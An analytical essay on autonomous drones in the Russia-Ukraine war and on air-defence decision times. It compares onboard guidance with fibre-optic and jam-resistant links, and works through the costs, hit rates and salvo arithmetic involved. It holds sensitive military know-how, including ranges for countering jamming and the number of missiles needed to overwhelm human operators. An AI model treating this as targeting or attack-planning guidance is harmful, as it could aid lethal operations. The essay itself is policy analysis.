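The first public reports of a Molniya without a control antenna come from Beskrestnov. On July 1, 2026, Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026) relayed a post from his Telegram channel about a Molniya that had hit a Ukrainian facility without a pilot. Two days later, Litnarovych's *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (2026) quoted him as saying that the drone "had only a camera and a computer". That article cites Defence Blog, which cites Beskrestnov, so the stories published that week are not independent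 sources on this wreck.

Others were seeing similar drones, though. sUAS News (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* that Ukrainian units had shot down Molniyas with AI components near Zaporizhzhia in late June. On July 3, Zakharchenko (2026) warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that conventional drone detectors might give no early warning of them. Many detectors rely on picking up a drone's radio transmissions, and these drones don't transmit.

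On July 6, a different Molniya exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the evidence from a New York Times investigation published in August. The drone flew in a group of about six, and none transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside the drones, which had cameras but no antennas. The data was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view the stored terrain images and the code, which they said showed the types of object the drone was trained to attack.

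The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that no operator was steering by radio. They don't show that the drone chose a target, since it could have flown to a fixed point by matching terrain images. Only the code bears directly on target selection, and the public has only the Ukrainian experts' description of it. Outsiders have checked some of the hardware. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other Molniyas, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that it had made them, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

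The Molniya may also have decided less for itself than the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests. Operators sent it to a particular gas station, and its software was reportedly looking for propane tanks. The drone never reached them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and detonated near people sheltering below.

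If the operators had chosen the gas station as the target, the software only picked the point to hit, as terminal guidance might steer toward the engine of a truck the pilot has marked. The drone would then arguably be semi-autonomous under the American definition. If the software would have attacked any propane tank it recognized, it was selecting targets. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defense, takes the second view: "Machines are making decisions to strike." The published accounts don't say how tightly the operators confined the search.

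Meduza reports that, according to former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukrainian forces are also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. It adds that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

### Why steering makes selection easier

A tracker needs a box around an object before it can start. In the test outside Kyiv, a pilot supplied the box, but a developer can have recognition software supply it instead. The later steps, from following the object between frames to steering into it, stay the same.

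A drone that only steers itself to a target therefore already carries much of what it would need to select one. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that the company's image-recognition tools allow a drone to navigate without a human, to choose a target or to fly toward one. The computer in the Lupynis already runs a neural network that recognizes vehicles, tanks and flying objects, although a pilot selects the target. The company's safeguard is thus a software choice, which a customer or a later version could change without adding a sensor.

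Civilian work can supply the same technology. ZALA Aero, the Lancet's manufacturer, sells software called IRRA that examines live video from inspection drones and flags damaged pipelines or the edges of a wildfire. CSIS thinks the Lancet operator's "Ira" is probably this software. Inspection and attack drones look for different things, but in both cases a computer on the drone finds an object in video and reports where it is.

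A drone that can steer itself only at the end of its flight needs a pilot to bring it within sight of the target. Navigation by stored images lets it cross 40 km of jammed territory by itself, but nobody can mark a target for it once it arrives. Its makers can give it a fixed point or a picture of one particular target, which works for a fuel depot but not for vehicles that move around. To be much use against those, it has to search for them itself.

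Some parts of the pilot's job are harder to hand over to software. A network trained to recognize trucks goes by their appearance, and an army truck may look just like a grocer's. A pilot who marks a truck may have watched it unload ammunition an hour earlier, but that knowledge plays no part in the decision if the recognition software picks the target.

### Has anyone fielded a fully autonomous drone?

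*Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", where the "edge" is the drone itself as opposed to a distant command center. A few pages later, it says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine", which seems at first to contradict the earlier claim.

For the first claim, Bondar and Mande have in mind a drone that is given a goal and then plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. None of the drones above is known to do all of this. The Molniya followed a programmed course to a place that an operator had chosen, and could not get past a building. The V2U depends on pictures that someone loads before the flight, so people at least decide where it can navigate. Ordinary strike missions are even less autonomous,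 since it takes three to six people to get one FPV drone to its target. CSIS's April study likewise says that Russia has achieved "functional independence at the tactical edge" but not comprehensive autonomy.

The evidence for the second claim is that the V2U reportedly has no operator link, carries a computer able to run recognition software, and has made attacks in which the drones seemed to pick their own targets. This evidence bears on the narrower question of whether a drone can select and engage a target without an operator. The American definition requires only that, so a weapon can meet it while flying a route that a person drew. Bondar and Mande evidently use "fully autonomous" in this narrower sense, because they apply it to the V2U right after denying that anyone has end-to-end autonomy.

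Read this way, the claims are compatible, but the second is stated more confidently than the evidence supports. In April, CSIS wrote that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. The July paper drops the "likely" without offering new findings about the V2U. The Molniya code that Ukrainian experts described in August is more direct evidence of onboard target selection than anything public about the V2U, although in that case an operator had picked the gas station.

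## Does onboard guidance work better than a link that resists jamming?

A force that loses drones to jamming can install software that guides the drone without a link at the end of its flight, or it can build a link that the enemy can't jam. Russia and Ukraine have done both. The choice matters a lot for human control, because a pilot with a protected link can turn the drone away a second before impact, while a pilot whose drone has locked on and then lost its link can't.

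CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from about 10–20% to about 70–80%.

### Where the 70–80% comes from

CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and says several people from different military organizations and companies agreed on these figures. It describes no controlled test that counted every launch as the same crews flew similar missions with and without the software. Agreement among interviewees is a poor substitute for such a test, because people in a small industry hear the same numbers from one another and some of them sell the modules.

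It's also unclear what the interviewees were counting. Suppose that 60 out of every 100 drones get close enough to a target for the pilot to lock on. Even a perfect tracker would then produce only 60 hits per 100 launches. To get 75 hits, at least 75 drones would have to reach that point with working parts and a working command link, in usable weather. Jajcay's FPV team, which hit its targets 20 to 30% of the time, lost many drones to broken components and bad weather, which a tracker can't fix. Some interviewees may therefore have been counting only the drones that had locked on, while the 10–20% seems to describe whole missions, in which case the two numbers don't measure the same thing.

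CSIS summarizes the improvement as making strikes "three to four times more likely to succeed," but this fits only the top of its starting range, 20%. Rising from 20% to 70 or 80% is a 3.5- to 4-fold increase, while rising from 10% would be a seven- or eightfold increase.

The bigger problem is which pilots are used for comparison. According to the same CSIS report, highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without the software. The table divides 1 by each success rate to get drones per hit. The last column assumes a $500 drone and adds $100 for guidance, the top of CSIS's $50–100 range for The Fourth Law's module.

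| Who or what flies the last stretch | Reported success | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot | 10–20% | 5 to 10 | $2,500–5,000 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2 to 3.3 | $1,000–1,700 |
| Onboard guidance | 70–80% | about 1.3 | $750–860 |

With guidance, an ordinary pilot uses between four and nine fewer drones per hit, while a skilled pilot uses only one or two fewer. An army could therefore get most of the reported gain by training its ordinary pilots to be very good, if it had the time.

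CSIS also says that units now need one or two drones per target, down from eight or nine. This matches the table well, since eight or nine drones per hit means a success rate of 11 to 12%. But it probably isn't separate evidence, because the numbers come from the same round of interviews, and anyone who believes the success rate is 12% will also say that a hit takes eight or nine drones.

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that drones with onboard guidance land within a "reasonable radius", so a drone will probably hit a tank but not necessarily where the armor is thin. With the VGI-9 module, a pilot who still has a link can steer the drone toward the weak spot during its final dive. If the link is lost, the drone may only disable a vehicle that a good pilot would have destroyed.

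The modules would still be worth buying even if they helped far less than CSIS's interviewees believe. At the prices in the table, guidance adds 20% to the cost of a drone, so it pays for itself if it raises a skilled pilot's success rate from 40% to above 48%.

### What other figures there are

Ukraine collects data that could answer much of this question. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) describes how crews upload video of each strike to DELTA, the military's battlefield software, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defense technology agency, verify it. Recorded hits rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October.

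These are counts of hits, and a success rate also needs the number of launches. Molloy puts Ukraine's drone use in 2025 at a little over 200,000 a month, but dividing January's hits by that figure wouldn't give a reliable success rate. The launches are from a different year, and the hits include those by reusable bombers, each of which can make many hits before it is lost. Molloy notes that one of these bombers, the Vampire, was the most effective strike system of 2025 according to the points scheme with which Ukraine rewards its drone units. The calculation would give a success rate of about 50%, which is the most that highly skilled pilots reach and several times the 10–15% that operators give for most FPV missions.

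The National Guard's figures have a similar gap. In a November 2026 article for Ukrinform, Oleksandr Pivnenko writes that the Guard's drone crews hit targets twice as often in 2026 as before, and destroyed them more than four times as often. If both figures are right, the share of hits that destroy the target has at least doubled. Larger warheads, better pilots, more crews and changes in record-keeping could all have contributed. Pivnenko attributes the growth to command, training and technology together.

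Bad visibility hampers both pilots and software. In November 2025, as Molloy recounts, a column of Russian vehicles drove into Pokrovsk during several days of dense fog, which kept Ukrainian drones from seeing it. A better link wouldn't have helped, because the pilot still couldn't have seen the vehicles through the camera, and a tracker using the same camera would have had nothing to lock on to. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow and darkness among the conditions that degrade both ordinary and infrared cameras. Thermal cameras work fairly well in darkness but cost more.

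The CSIS summary says that recognition software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. But its list of obstacles says that decoys and camouflage confuse both algorithms and operators, and that developers must keep retraining their models as the enemy changes its methods. Both statements can be true at different times, since a newly trained model may catch a decoy that fools a tired soldier and then fail against next month's version. CSIS gives no error rates for either the software or the operators. Simple terminal guidance doesn't help against decoys, because it follows whatever the pilot marked.

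### How many drones carry guidance software

According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. If the 70–80% figure had been both correct and easy to reproduce, a country so short of soldiers would probably have bought many more, although the software was new and procurement is slow even in wartime.

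The numbers have grown since, but neither side seems to have a public total for 2026. The 50,000 guided FPV drones that Germany is financing are five times the 2024 purchase, but only about 1% of the 4.5 million FPV drones that Ukrainian companies made in 2025, by Molloy's count. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly The Fourth Law's guided drone, which could mean hundreds of drones or tens of thousands. The evidence for Russia consists of wrecks and sightings of the V2U and the antenna-less Molniya, which isn't enough to work out what share of its drones have onboard guidance.

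The adoption figure for links that resist jamming is much clearer. In *20% to 70%*, Vivdych (2026) reported in September that fibre-optic drones had risen from about a fifth to 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses. The Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, and other parts may have a different mix. Still, this large force faced jamming and now mostly uses drones that a pilot controls through a cable.

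### The drone on a cable

A fibre-optic drone carries a reel of glass fibre, about as thick as fishing line, and lets it out as it flies. Commands travel down the fibre as pulses of light, and video comes back the same way. A jammer has no effect on this link because the drone doesn't receive its commands by radio. The pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact.

This makes fibre the best test of whether jamming forces weapons to become autonomous. If jamming were the only problem and fibre had no drawbacks, nobody would need terminal autonomy within the cable's range.

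Beskrestnov first documented a Russian fibre-optic drone on March 7, 2024, and Molloy writes that Ukrainians had copied it a week later. It was the first answer to jamming that spread widely, and it kept the pilot in control. Kostiuk and colleagues date the turn to AI guidance to the following year. One of Molloy's interviewees says that radio-controlled FPV drones are still relevant, and 30% of the National Guard's drones still aren't on cables. Kostiuk and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they say that the fibre-optic drone made the contest between jammers and radios obsolete.

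The cable's reach has grown quickly. Molloy gives 15 to 25 km as typical for both sides in January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50 km and of Russian attempts at 65 km. Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, reports that by November a Chinese company was selling reels of up to 100 km in Russia. The sale of these reels doesn't show that a drone has flown that far, and the fibre's weight is an obstacle. Standard coated telecom fibre weighs roughly 70 g per kilometer. The table below uses that figure to give the weight of the fibre without the reel's casing, and the prices are explained after it.

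| Cable length | Weight of fibre | Cost at $4 per km | Cost at $30 per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.7 kg | $40 | $300 |
| 20 km | 1.4 kg | $80 | $600 |
| 50 km | 3.5 kg | $200 | $1,500 |
| 100 km | 7 kg | $400 | $3,000 |

Every kilogram of fibre is a kilogram less of explosive or battery. A small FPV drone can lift only a few kilograms, so the longest cables need a larger aircraft, such as Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. In NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026), Beskrestnov reports that Russian forces stepped up their use of cable-controlled Molniyas in several parts of the front in November. In July, Russia was flying the same drone with no control antenna. Russia has therefore used both onboard guidance and a fibre link on one airframe within five months, which suggests that neither has made the other unnecessary.

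The cable also causes problems. It can snag on trees and break, and a drone with a broken cable and no other guidance is lost. One of Molloy's interviewees says that pilots in the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region had to fly so slowly to protect the cable that Ukrainian soldiers could see the drones coming and shoot them down with shotguns. At a more normal 60 km/h, a 20 km flight takes 20 minutes, and a pilot has to attend to it throughout. So much discarded fibre now lies on the ground around Pokrovsk that it winds into the running gear of vehicles and stops them.

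A cable also has advantages over an unjammed radio link. It works behind hills and below the horizon. Soldiers have flown cable-controlled drones along hallways and down stairs into basements, where a radio-controlled drone would lose its signal at once. Crews can also land one beside a road and wait for a vehicle to pass. The drone and its controller send no radio signals that could reveal the drone or the pilot's position.

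There is no good public hit rate for fibre-optic drones to compare with CSIS's 70–80%, which leaves a large gap in the comparison. The cable removes losses from jamming, interference and terrain, but adds losses from snagging, slow flight and a heavier load. It doesn't improve the pilot's skill. The National Guard's hits became more frequent in the same year that its fibre share was reported at 70%, but too much else changed to attribute the increase to the cable.

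### What fibre costs now

One of Molloy's interviewees, whose company built a fibre drone in 2022, paid $1,000 for a 500 m spool, or $2,000 per kilometer. Mass production brought the price down to a few dollars per kilometer in 2024 and 2025, but it rose again in 2026. Vesti, a Russian state outlet, cites the Financial Times for a rise from about $4 to $30 per kilometer since the spring. Vesti has an interest in bad news about Ukrainian drone production, but the Ukrainian manufacturer BlueBird Tech reports a tenfold increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage*. The article attributes the increase to the construction of AI data centers, which need the same glass.

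The two armies also compete to buy fibre from China. 15min's *Rusija masiškai superka kinišką šviesolaidį dronams ir stumia iš rinkos Ukrainą* (2026) reports that Russia is buying it up on a large scale and pushing Ukraine out of the market. Tom's Hardware reports that Russia has secured 37 million miles (about 60 million km). According to the Financial Times report, Ukraine has difficulty securing supplies because its purchases go through hundreds of separate companies and middlemen.

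Estimates of this market's size are hard to reconcile. The same report forecasts that drone makers will want up to 146 million km of fibre by the end of 2026, 155% more than a year earlier. At 20 km per drone, that is enough for about 7 million drones. Monitor's *Podatkovni centri sprožili krizo tudi na bojišču v Ukrajini* (2026) says that Russia and Ukraine have each been making tens of thousands of fibre drones a month in recent years, which is probably well under a million a year for each country. Longer cables, stockpiling and a steep rise in output this year would explain part of the gap. On either estimate, fibre drones far outnumber the guided drones known to have been ordered.

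The rise in fibre prices changes the comparison with guidance software. In the spring, the fibre for a 10 km flight cost about $40, slightly less than the cheapest guidance module. It now costs $300, and the fibre for a 20 km flight costs $600, more than the assumed $500 price of the drone. With the 20 km reel, each hit costs at least $1,100, even if the drone never misses. A guided drone that hits only 55% of the time would match that. An army that considers only cost per hit would now choose the software wherever it works.

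Onboard guidance can fail against a strong jammer, because the pilot still has to mark the target by radio and the jammer can break that link before the drone is close enough. In that case, a guided drone's success rate may be near zero, and a fibre-optic cable is worth its price.

### Radio links that are harder to jam

Frequency hopping can protect a link without a cable. The transmitter and receiver change channel many times a second in a secret order they share. A jammer that can't predict the order has to spread its power thinly over all the channels. Frequency hopping adds hardly any weight, but it needs a better radio, and a jammer close to the drone may still be strong enough to block the signal.

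The American company Skydio told CSIS that its older X2 drone used fixed frequencies, lost contact under Russian jamming and got a bad reputation with Ukrainian troops. Its successor, the X10D, can resist jamming, and Skydio has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. Another American firm, Shield AI, had its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft pass a test against seven powerful jammers at once on a Ukrainian range. Early V-BATs had relied on frequency hopping and stronger transmitters, but the one in this test also carried navigation software that works without GPS, so the result doesn't show how much the link contributed. These aircraft also cost much more than an FPV drone. CSIS noted that many FPV pilots still used analogue video because it is cheap and reliable.

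A directional antenna concentrates the operator's signal on the drone, as a flashlight's reflector concentrates light. In the earlier example, a 10-watt jammer cut the link when the drone was 3.2 km from the jammer. If the operator's antenna makes the signal ten times as strong toward the drone, the link holds until the drone is 1.2 km from the jammer. The operator has to keep the antenna pointed at the drone, and hills still block the signal. One soldier told Molloy that new antennas and signal boosters let his unit fly a small commercial drone 15 km out and 15 km back instead of 3 km, "if we are lucky" and nobody is jamming. A stronger signal is also easier for the enemy to find, and Molloy's interviewees put antennas well away from the crew because drone operators have become the most sought-after targets on the battlefield.

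Another way to resist jamming is to use a relay drone, which hovers high up behind the attacking drone and passes signals along. The commands then reach the attacking drone from a shorter distance and clear the trees. In the same example, with a 1-watt relay hovering 4 km from the jammer, the link holds until the attacking drone is just under 1 km from the jammer. The relay can't go much closer, because at 3.2 km the jammer would cut the relay's link to the operator. This method requires another aircraft and more crew, and an enemy who shoots down the relay cuts off every drone that depends on it.

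*Ukraine deploys homemade 'flying modems' in daring drone attack* (Haslam, 2026) describes a well-prepared mission in which relays kept the link working despite jamming. In November 2026, Ukraine attacked the Crimean Bridge using a chain of airborne relays, or "flying modems", instead of Starlink, and kept live video from the drones while Russia tried to jam the signal. Using several extra aircraft to keep a pilot in control made sense for drones carrying 1,200 kg payloads, but it would not for a $500 drone hunting a single truck.

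Satellite links have the longest reach, and they are hard to jam from the ground because their antennas point at the sky. Kostiuk and colleagues count tens of thousands of satellite terminals in Ukrainian use for all purposes, but the terminals are bulky and costly for a small drone. The main weakness of satellite links is dependence on a single provider. In February, SpaceX cut Russian units off from Starlink. Some Russian drones instead carry SIM cards and use Ukraine's mobile phone networks, which works only where those networks have coverage and the drones go undetected.

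A force can also destroy the jammer before the main attack, as one of Molloy's interviewees described. A fibre-optic drone suits this job well because the jammer can't affect it. The tactic is worthwhile against a large station that protects a whole area, but less so when every truck has its own small jammer, because each target then requires an extra drone.

Many crews will want both a jam-resistant link and onboard guidance, because the two also complement each other. In the example, the antenna and the relay both kept the link working to within about 1 km of the jammer, which is roughly the distance at which Ukrainian software recognized targets in combat. A modest improvement to the radio can therefore be enough to let a pilot mark the target before the software takes over.

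### Reasons for onboard guidance that have nothing to do with jamming

Armies would still buy guidance software if jamming stopped, mainly because good pilots are scarce. FPV pilots need many hours of practice because they control pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand, without the automatic stabilization of a consumer drone. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the automated functions in half an hour to a day. Shorter training may matter more than the hit rate to an army that is losing pilots and has few recruits.

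Onboard guidance also helps against moving targets. A drone flying at 20 m/s behind a truck doing 15 m/s closes the gap at 5 m/s, so the last 300 m take a minute. If the truck is driving toward the drone, the gap closes at 35 m/s and the pilot has less than nine seconds. If the truck is crossing from the side, the pilot has to correct constantly, which software is good at. The VGI-9 can reportedly hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h, and the makers of ZIR put its limit at 64 km/h, with an accuracy of about 90 cm.

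Delay makes moving targets even harder to hit. With the two- to three-second delay that some Ukrainian operators reported, a truck travelling at 15 m/s moves 30 to 45 m before the pilot's correction takes effect. A fibre-optic cable removes nearly all the transmission delay, since light crosses 20 km of glass in about a ten-thousandth of a second. Delay is therefore a reason to prefer onboard guidance to a slow radio or satellite link, but not to a cable.

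No link can fix the shortage of pilots. A cable ties one pilot to one drone for the whole flight. Terminal guidance doesn't free the pilot for long either, since it takes over only for the last kilometer or so. It makes an average pilot more useful, but that pilot still couldn't fly five drones at once unless the drones could navigate and search for targets themselves. CSIS describes the central aim of Ukraine's military as taking soldiers out of direct combat and replacing them with machines, because Russia has so many more men. The shortage of people pushes harder toward automated target selection than jamming does, although Ukrainian officials told CSIS that they want people to keep making the decision to engage.

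### How much autonomy does jamming force?

Within about 20 km of the operator, an army can keep live control of its drones despite jamming by flying them on fibre-optic cable. The cable adds to the cost of each drone, requires a smaller warhead and slows the flight, and every drone in the air needs a trained pilot. Ukraine's National Guard has evidently accepted these drawbacks. If fibre stays at $30 per kilometer, more units will probably switch to guidance software for ordinary targets and save the cables for places where the jamming is worst. They would be switching to save money, so a new fibre factory could reverse the change by lowering the price.

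If jamming cuts the link after the pilot has locked on to a target, the pilot loses only the chance to abort in the last 25 to 50 seconds.

At ranges of hundreds of kilometers, whether onboard guidance works better than a link depends on the target. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone was reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries by early 2025. According to CSIS, it flew parts of its route on its own, but an operator mostly steered the final approach by hand, to targets more than 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials wouldn't tell CSIS how they maintained the link. Live control at that distance is therefore possible for missions that come with a 15-to-20-page plan, but it is much harder to arrange for the 7,000 long-range drones that Ukraine launched in March 2026 alone, by Molloy's count. Those drones need to navigate by themselves, but a person can still choose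 a fixed target such as a refinery days in advance.

The hardest case is a moving vehicle 30 to 80 km behind the front. An operator cannot choose that vehicle before launch and may have no link to the drone when it arrives, because the longest cables are only beginning to reach that far and a relay or satellite link may not be available. An army therefore has to accept a drone that selects its own targets, pay a great deal for a link, or leave the vehicle alone. Russia has been flying the Molniya at this distance, in July without an antenna and in November on a cable.

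## How much time does a missile salvo leave for a human decision?

A crew with working radios and full authority to fire can still run out of time. Ships are the clearest case. Many anti-ship missiles fly a few meters above the water, where the curve of the earth hides them from the ship's radar for most of their flight. When one comes over the horizon, it is usually less than two minutes away.

### From the horizon to the ship

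The formula for a drone's radio horizon also works for radar. A radar 20 m above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 m from about 28 km away. The missile covers that distance in 92 seconds at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, and in 32 seconds at 850 m/s.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar and its software need 10 seconds to confirm that the new contact is real and work out its course, and the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 5 km away. An interceptor flying at 900 m/s takes about 6 seconds to get there. The slower missile reaches the 5 km mark 75 seconds after it appears, which leaves the crew about 60 seconds to decide. The faster one reaches it in 27 seconds, which leaves 11 seconds.

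That assumes the first interceptor hits. A crew that wants 5 seconds to see the result and then time for another shot has about 46 seconds to decide whether to fire at the slower missile. Against the faster one, the crew has no time for a second shot however quickly it decides, because it would have to launch the first interceptor less than a second after the missile appeared, before the software had finished tracking it.

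A taller mast helps only a little. Doubling the radar's height to 40 m adds 25 seconds of warning against the slower missile and 9 against the faster one. An aircraft carrying a radar at 9,000 m could detect the slower missile from about 400 km away, or 22 minutes of warning at 300 m/s. That would give the crew plenty of time, if the aircraft is in the air when the attack comes and can send its radar data to the ship.

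A real attack gives a rough check on these numbers. On January 30, 2024, a cruise missile fired by Houthi forces in Yemen came within a mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. According to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, American destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the speed of Houthi cruise missiles at around 1,100 km/h. At that speed, a missile takes about 42 seconds to travel eight miles and about 5 seconds to travel one.

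Nobody has shown that the missile got so close because people decided too slowly. The official quoted in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) declined to explain why the ship hadn't stopped the missile with its longer-range weapons. An interceptor may have missed, or the radar may have picked up the missile late.

### When targets arrive faster than decisions

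With several missiles in the air, some must also wait while the crew deals with others. Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to look at one object, check whether it has identified itself, and approve or refuse a shot. The table applies this to the two missiles above and to a slow propeller drone flying at 100 m, with the same interceptor and, as before, 10 seconds for tracking.

| Threat | First seen at | Time to impact | Time left for decisions | Targets one operator can judge |
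|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s | 28 km | 92 seconds | 60 seconds | 6 |
| Missile at 850 m/s | 28 km | 32 seconds | 11 seconds | 1 |
| Drone at 50 m/s | 60 km | 20 minutes | 18 minutes | about 100 |

If twelve of the slower missiles appear together, one operator has time to judge only six. If a person must approve every target, the ship can't fire at the other six, and they get through. A second operator could handle those six, but the attacker could overwhelm both operators by firing twenty-four missiles. Against twelve of the faster missiles, the ship would need twelve operators working without interfering with each other.

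If the slower missiles appear 5 seconds apart instead of all at once, the operator keeps up for longer because each missile's 60-second window starts when it appears. But each decision takes 10 seconds, so the operator still falls behind. The first eleven decisions come in time, and the twelfth comes 5 seconds late.

The 10 seconds are an assumption, and a well-drilled operator might need only 5. That would double the numbers in the last column, but the problem would remain because an attacker can usually add missiles more easily than a ship can add qualified people.

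Air defence systems can track far more objects than an operator can judge. According to the US Navy fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System*, the radar in American destroyers' combat system can track more than 100 objects at once. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, cites reports that Russia's S-400 can engage up to 36 targets at once. An operator who spent 10 seconds approving each target would need 6 minutes to approve all 36.

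The operator can also make one decision about the whole salvo. An order to engage everything low and fast coming from the north takes 10 seconds and leaves 50. The operator has then decided to fight, and roughly what to fight, but hasn't judged each contact individually. If one of the twelve contacts is a friendly helicopter returning home, the order may cover it too.

The crew could spend the remaining 50 seconds looking for such mistakes. That is enough time to check five of the twelve contacts, so checking helps much more if the software can point out the doubtful ones than if all twelve look the same on the screen.

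### What the crew does in each mode

Air defence systems usually let the crew choose how much to approve. The main difference between the modes is that if the operator does nothing, the weapon fires in automatic mode but not in manual or semi-automatic mode.

The Patriot, an American ground-based missile system, has had both a semi-automatic and an automatic mode from the start. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In both modes, the radar and software detect and classify an object, and the crew adds information from other sources and applies the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the operator must then authorize the engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

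Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the United States built to stop Soviet nuclear missiles. Once someone authorized Safeguard to start, a computer controlled the engagement. That made sense in a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there were few other objects it could hit. Patriot operates lower, among aircraft, and the Army at first instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because, Hawley explains, engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part directly. He complains that the mode is mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence it.

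Before a deployment, Aegis operators write if-then rules for the system called "doctrine statements", according to *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Navy officer's paper for the Naval War College. The rules use an object's position, speed, course and type, and whether it answers an electronic identification signal. Under one such rule, the system might treat an unidentified object as a missile if it is flying low and fast toward the ship. The crew should revise the rules when the ship moves to a region with different threats.

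Aegis can go from detection to launch on these rules alone, but Montgomery writes that the Navy deliberately puts a person in between. The rules call for approval, and a keyed switch can disable the missile launchers. Operators explained to her that they regard the decision to use lethal force as the commanding officer's and that they don't fully trust the system, partly because coastlines and turbulent air can produce false radar contacts. NAVSEA, the Navy command that develops ships and their weapons, says operators select a weapon, but the software still calculates when to fire and where the interceptor will meet the target.

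Montgomery thinks this arrangement is becoming dangerous. She opens with a fictional destroyer on peacetime patrol in the South China Sea, sunk by missiles flying at three times the speed of sound while the ship's launchers are switched off. Her story isn't evidence, but the arithmetic supports her concern, since a missile at that speed takes about 27 seconds to reach the ship from the horizon. A captain who expects an attack can change modes beforehand. The captain in her story doesn't expect one, so the crew depends on the mode chosen hours earlier.

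Phalanx, the gun that saved the Gravely, is for threats that get past a ship's other defenses. According to the US Navy, it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, then assesses whether it destroyed them, all by itself. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), a Navy article, says the Navy created such weapons for responses that "exceed human reaction times". The crew decides when to put the gun in automatic mode and can stop it.

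Bode and Watts quote a British minister who told Parliament in 2014 that even with Phalanx, "a human is required to authorise weapons release". That is hard to reconcile with the American description of the operator's role, unless switching the gun to automatic counts as authorization. If it does, one authorization can cover every shot until someone switches the gun back.

Israel's Iron Dome, which mainly intercepts short-range rockets, calculates where each rocket will land and can ignore those heading for open ground. People therefore exercise much of their control beforehand, by choosing which areas to protect. The journal article *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* says Iron Dome has a "completely autonomous defensive mode". It is hard for outsiders to establish how often crews use it. Bode and Watts warn that this is true of air defence generally,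 because armed forces keep their rules of engagement secret and may not use all the automation they have.

Bode and Watts found that many close-in systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and Russia's Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode. An operator who needs 10 seconds to check a target would still be checking when the gun fired. Bode and Watts argue that at such speeds, a rule requiring human approval becomes in practice a brief chance to veto, and human control over the individual attack becomes "meaningless".

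The six-second figure comes from open sources, including manufacturers that may overstate speed, but even twelve seconds wouldn't help the operator much. A better reply to Bode and Watts is that the crew has already exercised most of its control before those seconds begin. If a ship is alone on the open ocean and its gun may fire only at objects coming straight at it at nearly the speed of sound, the operator will have almost no mistakes to veto, but near an airport the six seconds matter a great deal.

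### Ballistic missiles leave minutes

A ballistic missile climbs high above the horizon, so radars can detect it from much farther away than a missile that skims the sea. MIT OpenCourseWare slides on Patriot (2004) give flight times of 3 to 4 minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and 6 to 7 minutes for the longer-range Al Hussein. A ballistic missile takes roughly 12 minutes to fly from Iran to Israel.

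Even several minutes may not be enough if approval has to come from a distant headquarters. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force required its own authorization for every Patriot launch, and Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon to get it. A three-minute flight might give the crew at the console time to decide, but not to explain the situation to headquarters and wait for an answer.

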